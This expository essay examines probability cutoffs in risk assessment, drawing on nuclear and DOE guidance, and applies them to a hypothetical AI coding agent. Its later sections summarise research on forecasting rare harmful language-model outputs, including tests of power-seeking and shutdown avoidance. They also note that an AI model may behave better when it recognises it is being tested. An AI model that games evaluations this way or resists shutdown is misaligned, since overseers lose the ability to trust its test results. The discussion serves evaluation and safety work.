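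Departing from the rules does not always make an accident more likely, and some shortcuts are better than the official procedure. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, stresses that people never follow rules to the letter. Investigators who compare their behaviour with the rulebook after an accident can therefore nearly always find an "error".

An organisation may also have good reasons to accept known problems. The Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any one time, Dulac and colleagues report, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem that NASA had not fully resolved. It had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups. Dulac and colleagues argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if they could operate only after engineers had resolved all uncertainty. Waivers are at least deliberate,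 unlike gradual drift, but probably no one could keep 3,000 of them under close review.

Drift creates a problem for the nuclear analysts' rule that a model should match the plant "as operated". Suppose the engineers who review the coding agent's changes spend 20 minutes on each one in January and 4 minutes in December, and no serious bug has got through. If the company updates its baseline to 4 minutes, the baseline is accurate, but the shorter reviews no longer count as a departure from it. Keeping the old baseline would be no better if nobody works that way. The company needs to find out whether 4-minute reviews are good enough. It could plant known bugs in test changes and count how many the engineers catch.

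### An entry for normal operation

In Kaplan's set of triplets, harm that occurs when everything goes to plan belongs in the entry (S₀, p₀, x₀), where S₀ is the as-planned scenario, p₀ is its probability, and x₀ is the resulting harm. For a single task by a reliable system, p₀ will be close to 1, so most of the work is determining x₀. Assessors should leave the entry blank only if they have looked for harm and found none.

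Normal operation happens all the time, so a company can often measure the harm it causes by sampling ordinary use and following up with the people affected, but this does not work for rare departures from it. Assessing the two separately, as the NRC does for spent fuel in transport, helps a company choose the right method for each but does not show which risk is greater. A 20-minute outage of the monitor may harm nobody, while a supportive chatbot working as intended could do some harm every day.

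For the coding agent, x₀ might include a loss of knowledge. Even if every change is sound and every review careful, after a few years the company might have few engineers who understand its software well enough to repair it themselves. The company could test for this by asking a few engineers to fix a typical fault without the agent every six months. If the average time rises from two hours to six, the agent is causing a harm that no list of departures would include, and the company has to decide whether the benefits outweigh this harm.

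## Probability cutoffs and the harms they can leave out

An assessor who asks how each line of a baseline could fail can end up with more scenarios than anyone has time to analyse. The coding agent's company could list a power cut, a faulty update to the monitor, a bribed engineer, a flood in the data centre and a meteorite that destroys it. Many assessors shorten such a list by setting a probability cutoff and leaving out scenarios whose probability or yearly frequency falls below it.

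### What a cutoff is for

A probability cutoff saves work and keeps attention on the scenarios that could change a decision. For example, a meteorite strike would destroy a company's data centre whether or not the company used an AI agent, so studying the strike would not help anyone decide about the agent.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident Analysis for Aircraft Crash Into Hazardous Facilities* (2006) is a standard for analysts at the department's nuclear sites. They can stop the analysis if they estimate that aircraft will hit a facility less than once in a million years (10⁻⁶ per year). The standard's stated aim is to let analysts judge the risk without spending "excessive effort where it is not required". The department first issued it in 1996 and still listed it as current in 2024.

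Leaving a scenario out of the analysis is different from accepting its risk. Accepting a risk means deciding that the benefits justify the possible harm, which requires knowing how large the harm could be. Analysts usually never calculate that harm for the scenarios they screen out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequency Screening Guidelines*, an appendix to the standard, gives efficient use of resources as the main objective of screening. It calls the screened-out crashes "safe enough" only for the purpose of the standard, and reviewers can still evaluate them. However, it also places these crashes in the "risk acceptance" region of a risk chart, which makes it easy to confuse screening out a crash with accepting its risk.

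The department argues that zero risk is impossible without ending a programme, and that ending one can move the risk somewhere else. This is a good reason to stop analysing at some point, but not a reason to choose any particular number. The department admits that no screening value is universally accepted. Among its precedents for 10⁻⁶ is the US Food and Drug Administration's view that a "one in a million" chance of developing cancer is safe enough. That chance is hard to compare with a yearly frequency of plane crashes, even though the number is the same.

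### The Department of Energy's 2002 guidance

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them. The Department of Energy's *Recommendations for Analyzing Accidents under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2002) advises the department's staff on which accidents to include in these studies.

| Frequency of the accident scenario | Advice to analysts |
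|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per year or more | Analyse a representative range, from frequent small accidents to rare large ones |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per year | Generally unimportant, but consider it if the consequences may be very large |
| Less than 10⁻⁷ per year | Rarely needs examination |

The frequency is for the whole scenario, not just the initiating event. If a fire starts once in 1,000 years and the sprinklers fail in 1 of every 100 fires, the scenario "fire with failed sprinklers" has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year.

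The department does not regard a yearly frequency as the "bottom line", because what matters is the probability that the accident will happen during the project's lifetime. An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ over 30 years. Multiplying the frequency by the number of years works only when the result is small. For an event that happens on average once in T years, the probability of at least one occurrence in N years is:

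1 − (1 − 1/T)ᴺ

A "100-year storm" has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 100 years. The department wants analysts to report both the yearly frequency and the lifetime probability. Its cutoffs are still yearly because, it says, most facilities operate for only several decades. The same cutoffs would be much less strict for a project that lasted 1,000 years.

The department allows exceptions in both directions. Analysts should consider including an accident that is not reasonably foreseeable if it is physically possible and the public is very interested in it. They may gain little from studying an extremely rare earthquake, because it could destroy so much of the surrounding area that nobody could tell which harm the project had added. The department also tells analysts to report probability and consequence separately, for much the same reason that Kaplan and Garrick objected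 to multiplying them.

In its 2002 advice, the department cited regulations by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, under which "reasonably foreseeable" effects included low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The council has since rescinded its regulations, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) responded by moving most of its own environmental review procedures from the Code of Federal Regulations to a guidance document.

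The latest version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), still directs staff to analyse reasonably foreseeable effects, but only those with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the project. Its sections on identifying effects and judging their significance contain no frequency cutoff for accidents and do not mention the 2002 guidance. The 2002 numbers were only advice, and citing them as a current requirement would be unwise, but they remain a useful example of how a large agency has reasoned about rare accidents.

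### Cutoffs for other hazards

The U.S. Department of Energy allows a frequency cutoff for only some kinds of accident. Its *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Roll-Out*, a set of training slides on another of its nuclear safety standards, permits a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year for external events that people cause, such as aircraft crashes. The slides call such a cutoff "not appropriate" for operational events, which include fires, explosions and errors inside the facility.

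Analysts may leave out an operational event only if it is implausible, meaning that it would take many unlikely human errors that nobody has a reason to make, or that the laws of physics rule it out. The argument from physics cannot depend on the facility's own safety features. This seems sensible, because estimates of how often internal accidents happen usually assume that those features work. Under this rule, the coding agent's company could not ignore "the agent deletes the customer records" just because someone had calculated a low frequency for it.

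The rule for Yucca Mountain, a site in Nevada proposed for the permanent burial of nuclear waste, is stricter in another way. The department had to predict how well the site would contain the waste, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), its main assessments "shall not include consideration of" events with less than one chance in 100 million per year (10⁻⁸), so analysts cannot choose to include them.

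The Yucca Mountain cutoff is a hundred times lower per year than the one for aircraft crashes, but about three times more permissive over the project's lifetime, because the waste stays dangerous for much longer than a building stays in use. The NRC describes an earlier wording of the limit as one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal, which is the same yearly frequency. Over those 10,000 years, analysts may ignore an event with a probability of almost 10⁻⁴. For a building that lasts 30 years, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year lets them ignore only events with a lifetime probability below 3 × 10⁻⁵.

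The difference grows with the length of the assessment. In the copy of the rule published by FindLaw, some assessments continue beyond 10,000 years, and the yearly limit still applies to earthquakes and volcanic activity. An event with a yearly probability just below 10⁻⁸ has a nearly 1% chance of occurring over a million years.

Analysts can also disagree about whether an event falls above or below a cutoff. In *Approaches to Accident Analysis*, Mueller, Folga and Nabelssi (1996) reviewed six of the department's environmental impact statements and found that some included crashes by large aircraft, while others ruled them out as too improbable.

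### The wildfire at Los Alamos

In the late 1990s the department assessed the environmental risks of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to its 2002 guidance, the draft assessment covered fires at individual facilities in little detail, because other accidents at those facilities would have had worse consequences. It did not analyse a wildfire across the whole site.

At a public hearing, a forester from the nearby Santa Fe National Forest raised the issue of wildfires, as did the Department of the Interior in writing. The assessment team then looked into it and estimated that a wildfire would happen about once every 10 years. The final assessment came out in January 1999. Workers removed trees around important buildings and replaced wooden pallets with aluminium ones.

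In May 2000, the Cerro Grande fire burned about 9,000 acres of the laboratory, roughly 30% of its land, and about 50,000 acres around it. The only serious property damage inside the laboratory was to temporary structures such as trailers. The U.S. Department of Energy says that the fire closely resembled a scenario in the final assessment and that the preparations helped protect buildings. This is the department's own account, and nobody knows how much would have burned without the preparations. However, clearing fuel from around a building is a well-understood way to protect it.

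The department estimated that radioactive material released by a wildfire would cause 0.34 deaths from cancer, compared with about 16 for a moderate earthquake and 230 for a very large one. But because the wildfire was much more likely, its estimated yearly risk was 0.034 deaths, close to the 0.046 for the moderate earthquake and higher than the department's figure for the very large one. An analyst who studied only the accident with the worst consequences would have missed the wildfire's higher yearly risk.

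The analysts left wildfire out of the draft because they had compared consequences without looking closely at frequency. A frequency cutoff did not cause the omission, since 0.1 per year is 100,000 times higher than 10⁻⁶. The case is therefore better evidence for letting outsiders read a draft than against cutoffs. Harvard EELP's *NEPA — Department of Energy* (2025), a law school's record of regulatory changes, reports that the department has since made publishing draft environmental impact statements optional, so a forester with a similar warning today might have no draft to comment on.

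### Dividing one danger into many scenarios

A cutoff can remove large harms even if every probability is correct. One reason is that assessors decide how finely to divide events into scenarios.

Suppose a chemical site has 50 identical tanks, and each has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance per year of bursting and killing people in a nearby town. If the assessors list each tank as a separate scenario, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per year removes all 50. If they list "a tank bursts" as one scenario, its frequency is 50 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which is 25 times the cutoff. The danger to the town is the same either way. Over 30 years, the probability that at least one tank bursts is about 1 in 1,300.

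After grouping the tanks, the assessors have to add the frequencies together to see the danger to the town. If they instead follow the IAEA's rule for reactors and use the frequency of the group's most frequent member, the result is still 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The same issue arises with aircraft crashes. In *Review of DOE Standard 3014* (2019), staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees nuclear weapons sites, give the example of a facility with two buildings. If each building has a crash frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, the facility's combined frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year. The staff suggest that the combined figure may be the better one to compare with the cutoff if the buildings share one safety analysis. They would also prefer a cutoff based on the facility's lifetime.

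They describe a case at Los Alamos in which a contractor estimated that aircraft would hit a group of waste storage buildings 2.46 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. The contractor then reduced the vulnerable area by about 39% to allow for space without radioactive material, and made further reductions for retaining walls and vehicle barriers. The final estimate was 9.08 × 10⁻⁷, just below the cutoff. The staff thought this was a very favourable reading of the standard and that the contractor had not justified the size and position of the empty areas. Even people acting in good faith have an incentive to find a small reduction when it would end the analysis.

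Adding details to a scenario can have the same effect as dividing it. Suppose a toxic gas release has a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year and would do the most harm in weather that occurs 5% of the time. An analyst who studies only "a release in the worst weather" gets 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, below even the lower of the department's two cutoffs. If the analyst then drops the scenario, the assessment also omits releases in ordinary weather. The 2002 guidance warns that this "would never be appropriate". Analysts may use bad weather to calculate the consequences, but they should not include its probability when deciding whether to analyse the accident.

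An assessor could easily do this to the coding agent without meaning to. They might list "the agent deletes customer records" as one scenario, or list a separate scenario for each database, command and kind of task. As the assessor describes what could happen more carefully, each scenario becomes less likely.

These examples share a weakness with any cutoff applied to scenarios one at a time. Such a cutoff limits the probability of each scenario it removes, but not the screened-out risk, which is the total risk of all the removed scenarios.

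### Heavy tails

Even a single cutoff on a properly grouped list can remove much of the expected harm if losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events account for a large share of the total. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss X is larger than x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses twice as large are a quarter as common when α = 2 and 44% as common when α = 1.2.

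The share of the expected loss that comes from the largest events follows in a few steps. The largest fraction q of events are those above m × q^(−1/α). For α greater than 1, the average loss above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and the average of all losses is α/(α − 1) times m. Multiplying the average of the largest events by q, and dividing by the overall average, gives their share:

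share = q^(1 − 1/α)

Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and α = 1.2. The average loss is then $6,000. The largest 0.1% of losses start at about $316,000 and average about $1.9 million, so they contribute about $1,900 to the overall average. An assessor who drops them removes about 32% of the expected loss. With α = 2, dropping the top 0.1% would remove about 3%.

| Exponent α | Expected loss removed with the largest 0.1% of events | Expected loss removed with the largest 0.01% of events |
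|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 43% |

If a facility has a damaging accident of any size once in 1,000 years, accidents in the largest 0.1% happen once in a million years. The middle column then shows the effect of a cutoff at 10⁻⁶ per year, and the last column a cutoff at 10⁻⁷. For α = 1.2, lowering the cutoff tenfold reduces the share of the loss left out only from 32% to 22%. The department's advice to consider very large accidents between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ therefore helps, but in this example most of the omitted harm comes from accidents rarer than 10⁻⁷ per year.

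Real losses have an upper limit because the amount that can be destroyed is finite. Even if no loss in the example could exceed $1 billion, the largest 0.1% of events would still account for about 28% of the expected loss. With no upper limit and an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss would be infinite and this share would be undefined.

The exponents in the table are illustrative, and the coding agent's losses might have a much lighter tail. If the company can restore everything from backups within a day, the worst deletion may do little more damage than an ordinary one. A heavy tail is more plausible if the agent can also publish customer data or delete the backups.

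### One in a million of what?

A probability means little unless it is clear what it is a probability of. Even if a chatbot has only a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in each conversation, it will give such advice about once a day if it has a million conversations a day.

If conversations are independent and each has probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for the 100-year storm, with conversations in place of years. The chatbot would fail about 365 times a year, with at least one failure on about 63% of days. If the failures had a shared cause, such as a faulty update, most of them could happen on a few days without changing the average.

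The coding agent performs 2 million tasks a year, so a failure with a probability of one in a million per task would happen about twice a year. To reduce its frequency to 10⁻⁶ per year, the company would need a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³ per task. That is one failure in 2 trillion tasks, far more tasks than the company could test.

Not every AI failure has to be so rare. A company may reasonably tolerate a clumsy reply every day. But it cannot apply a nuclear industry cutoff, which is usually set per year, to a single conversation. For the chatbot, that would make the cutoff 365 million times more permissive.

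### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers often test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of showing a behaviour that occurs in one query out of a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour before it appears. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested. They used the fact that a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. They call the probability of a bad answer to a given query its "elicitation probability". A query that looks safe in an ordinary test can still have an elicitation probability above zero.

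The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then succeed about once in 60 attempts. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

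The researchers first applied the method to requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because this takes much less computation than generating and checking many answers.

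The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When it used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test results, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

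Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of many queries would produce the harmful answer. This probability could be high even when no single query was likely to do so. As with the 50 tanks, assessing each query separately can hide the combined risk.

A second set of experiments covered ordinary users rather than people seeking dangerous information. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model what job to do) and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being shut down or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with average errors of 0.14 against 0.18, when no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most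 needs a forecast. The researchers say that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive later. People trying to misuse a model can change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users may find new uses for the model. The researchers also checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the pattern to continue to billions of queries, but their results are much weaker evidence for that range.

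Forecasting would reduce some of these problems if developers continued it after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which would show how close the model is to producing a given behaviour and how much longer it could run at low risk. Developers would still have to decide which behaviours to look for.

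## What changes when the probabilities are uncertain

A cutoff can remove large harms even when every probability is correct, because assessors may split one danger into many scenarios or exclude a heavy tail. They seldom know the probabilities that accurately. Jones and colleagues could compare their forecasts of AI behaviour with real results, and their average error was still a factor of about 50. Nobody can make that comparison for an accident estimated to happen once in ten million years.

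The argument that uncertainty makes cutoffs unsafe has four premises:

1. A probability cutoff removes scenarios with a low estimated frequency, usually before anyone has calculated how much harm they would do.
2. The estimated frequency of a rare event may be wrong by a large factor.
3. If the estimate is close to zero, the true frequency can be much higher but only slightly lower.
4. Estimates are least reliable for events that nobody has observed, and many tail harms are of this kind.

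It follows that a cutoff which takes estimates at face value will sometimes remove a tail harm that is likely enough to matter.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) accepts the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it, but not for tiny probabilities. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ per year can be too high by at most 10⁻⁷. If the true frequency is 10⁻⁵, the estimate is too low by 99 times that amount.

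Premise 4 is easier to dispute. Lottery operators know the chance of a jackpot almost exactly, even if it is far below one in a million, because the rules of the draw fix it. No such rules fix the risks of an AI deployment, and estimates of those risks often rest on expert judgment. The premise therefore seems right for AI agents but wrong for lotteries, and a cutoff deserves more trust when the estimate comes from a mechanism that people understand.

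### Two estimates with the same median

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1 in 6, and only the result of the next throw is unknown. This is aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are unknown, which is epistemic uncertainty. Rare accidents usually involve both.

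Suppose analysts are 90% sure that an accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, but see a 10% chance that they have overlooked a weak part, which would make the frequency 10⁻⁵. Their median estimate of 10⁻⁷ is well below a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, but their mean estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, which is just above it.

More often, analysts have a continuous range of possible frequencies in mind. A common way to describe it is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell-shaped curve. The width of the range is its error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 10, the analysts see a 5% chance that the true frequency is more than ten times their median. The mean follows from two formulas, in which 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile:

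σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

| | Error factor 10 | Error factor 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median frequency per year | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| σ | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that the true frequency is above 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 21% |

If the cutoff is 10⁻⁶, analysts who compare it with the median will drop both scenarios, while those who use the mean will keep the one with the wider range, because its mean is five times the cutoff. With this median, the mean exceeds the cutoff when the error factor is above about 34.

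The mean is the better statistic for a cutoff. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the expected frequency, averaged over everything the analysts consider possible, equals the probability they should assign to the event. Means also add up correctly across scenarios. Suppose a regulator lets companies drop 1,000 scenarios, each with a median of 10⁻⁷ per year and an error factor of 100. Adding the medians gives an estimate of one accident in 10,000 years, but the expected number is one in about 200 years.

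However, the mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where analysts have the least evidence. In the wider estimate above, about 63% of the mean comes from a 0.7% chance that the frequency is above 10⁻⁴ per year. If the analysts could rule out such frequencies, the mean would fall to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, still above the cutoff. If they could rule out everything above 10⁻⁵, it would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and the scenario would drop out. They should therefore report the range along with the mean and explain what limits the upper end of the range.

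A rule based on the mean also gives analysts a reason to understate their uncertainty, since a narrower range around the same median is more likely to pass. Someone with no stake in the result should check the range. Garrick (2018) writes in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* that even in nuclear power, some analysts do not calculate a range at all.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

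An error factor covers only the uncertainty that analysts include in their calculation. Suppose the coding agent's company keeps three backups of its customer records, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unusable when engineers need it. Multiplying the three chances gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ that all of them are unusable, but this assumes that the backups fail independently. If one stolen password lets a person or an agent delete all three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of thousands, and estimating the 1 in 1,000 figure more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

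Ord and colleagues describe this problem with a formula. X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report that calculates a probability gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. Then:

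P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall probability is about 1,000 times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For larger risks, the correction might only change a probability of 10% to 10.001%, which would not affect any decision.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. These figures are only a rough guide to risk assessments, since many rounding errors do not change a conclusion and a major safety report may get more checking than an ordinary paper.

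Careful experts still make large mistakes. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They understood the physics but misapplied it. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside, so the theory available to him was inadequate. Analysts who only vary the numbers in a model are unlikely to find either kind of mistake.

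Particle colliders provide a test of the formula. Some people feared that a collider on Long Island, which began operating in 2000, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. The episode shows that a flaw in an important safety argument can go unnoticed, and that the estimated risk can still be low after the flaw is corrected.

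*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the larger collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be far larger than that, so the overall probability would be practically the same if the calculation gave 10⁻²⁰ instead.

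### Is the correction just another guess?

Critics can object that P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the calculated probability at 10⁻⁹ and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
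| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

However, an assessor who ignores the term and uses 10⁻⁹ as the overall probability is also making a bold guess, that the catastrophe is no more likely if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that people have to work with rough expert probabilities of risks from AI whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

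Ord and colleagues also show how to use the formula when the missing term is unknown, by calculating how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The Geneva collider could in theory have killed all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the overall probability of that disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. An assessor can then ask anyone who considers the experiment safe enough why they believe the probability is that low.

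This reply seems right, but it only shows that someone has to give an argument, and sometimes that is easy. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For the coding agent, the argument can rest on a physical limit. If one backup is on a disconnected disk in another building, the agent can't delete it, however badly the engineers have misjudged the agent's behaviour.

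A second argument also helps if it is independent. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed, if their flaws are unrelated. The physicists in Geneva argued that any black holes would quickly decay. They also argued that if black holes were stable and dangerous, those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two calculations by the same team from the same data would be much less reassuring.

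Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the calculated 10⁻⁹, the 10% chance that they are right would raise the overall estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

### What a clean test can show

A company can try to avoid such arguments by testing the system many times and counting the failures. If it finds none, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

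(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

If the coding agent completes 10,000 test tasks without deleting any customer records, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 2 million tasks a year, that would be 600 deletions. To show with the same confidence that the agent would cause no more than one deletion a year on average, the company would need 6 million test tasks without a deletion, which is three years of work for the agent.

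The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Companies often run the same test many times because an AI model's answers vary. If the 10,000 trials consist of 50 tasks repeated 200 times each, and failure depends mostly on the task, the company has closer to 50 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 6%, not 0.03%.

Paté-Cornell notes that test data are more valuable the more closely the tested part and its surroundings resemble the real ones. An AI agent might be tested on short changes to tidy sample code, then deployed on 20-year-old software with real passwords, vague instructions and tasks that last for hours. The rule of three would then bound the failure rate only for short changes to tidy code.

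Unlike pumps and pipes, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Invented company names might reveal the test, as might a suspiciously convenient opportunity to break the rules. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its clean results will partly reflect that recognition. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 provide evidence about its behaviour at work, so the upper bound rises to 3 in 1,000, or 6,000 deletions a year. If it recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound.

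The company could make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real past tasks in an isolated copy of its software. It could also keep counting deletions after release. If the agent did 2 million real tasks in a year without a deletion, the upper bound would be 1.5 in a million per task, so long as the company would have noticed a deletion and the agent's work does not change.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

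A scenario that nobody has identified receives no probability, so it counts the same as an impossible event in the calculated total. Lowering the cutoff will not add it, because it was never on the list.

In his 2018 speech, Garrick said his main criticism of quantitative risk analysis was that the assessments are incomplete. He was speaking mostly about nuclear power, where risk analysis is often considered most mature. He wanted studies to cover contaminated land, accidents at several reactors at once, damaged roads and communications, sabotage, and how operators might recover from an accident. He said analysts already know how to do much of this, but regulations do not require it and many managers think compliance is enough. Garrick had spent his career promoting risk analysis, so he had an interest in more ambitious studies. Still, his complaint suggests that many "unknown" scenarios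 are known to somebody, and that the assessors or their managers have chosen to leave them out.

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category at least lets the calculation account for scenarios that really are unknown. But operating experience lowers the upper bound on their frequency only slowly. If similar plants have run for a total of 1,000 years without an accident of an unlisted kind, the rule of three puts that bound at 3 in 1,000 per year. Lowering it to 10⁻⁶ per year would take 3 million years of operation without such an accident.

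The evidence for this category is also weaker than it looks. Analysts add a surprise to the list once it happens, so the category never has any recorded incidents, even if surprises are common. It would be fairer to count how many past accidents were missing from the list before they happened. The coding agent's company could do this after every incident. If 3 of its first 10 incidents had not been on the list, it should expect more surprises.

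Kaplan and Garrick argue that an incomplete list of scenarios is not a reason to avoid building reactors, since any alternative would have unlisted scenarios too. This is true, but the alternatives may differ in how much harm an unlisted scenario could do. For example, a coding agent that can only suggest changes has fewer ways to surprise its owners than one that can make them.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

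On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami then flooded the site and disabled most of the remaining power supply. Three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel melted. The IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes how the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had estimated the danger from tsunamis.

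The heights in the table are relative to a local sea-level marker. The main buildings of the four lowest-lying reactors stood at 10 metres.

| Year | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Height of a 1960 tsunami from Chile at a nearby port | 3.1 m, used for the design |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2006 | Trial of a probabilistic method | More than 10 m, with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year |
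| 2008 | Trial that assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 10.2 m in front of the reactors and 15.7 m elsewhere on the site |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

TEPCO responded to the standard estimates by raising pump motors, among other measures. It took no interim precautions in response to the much higher trial results, and the regulator did not require any. TEPCO pointed out that there was no record of a very large earthquake off Fukushima and that the standard method did not assume one. It asked the engineering society to review the question, and the review was still going on when the tsunami arrived.

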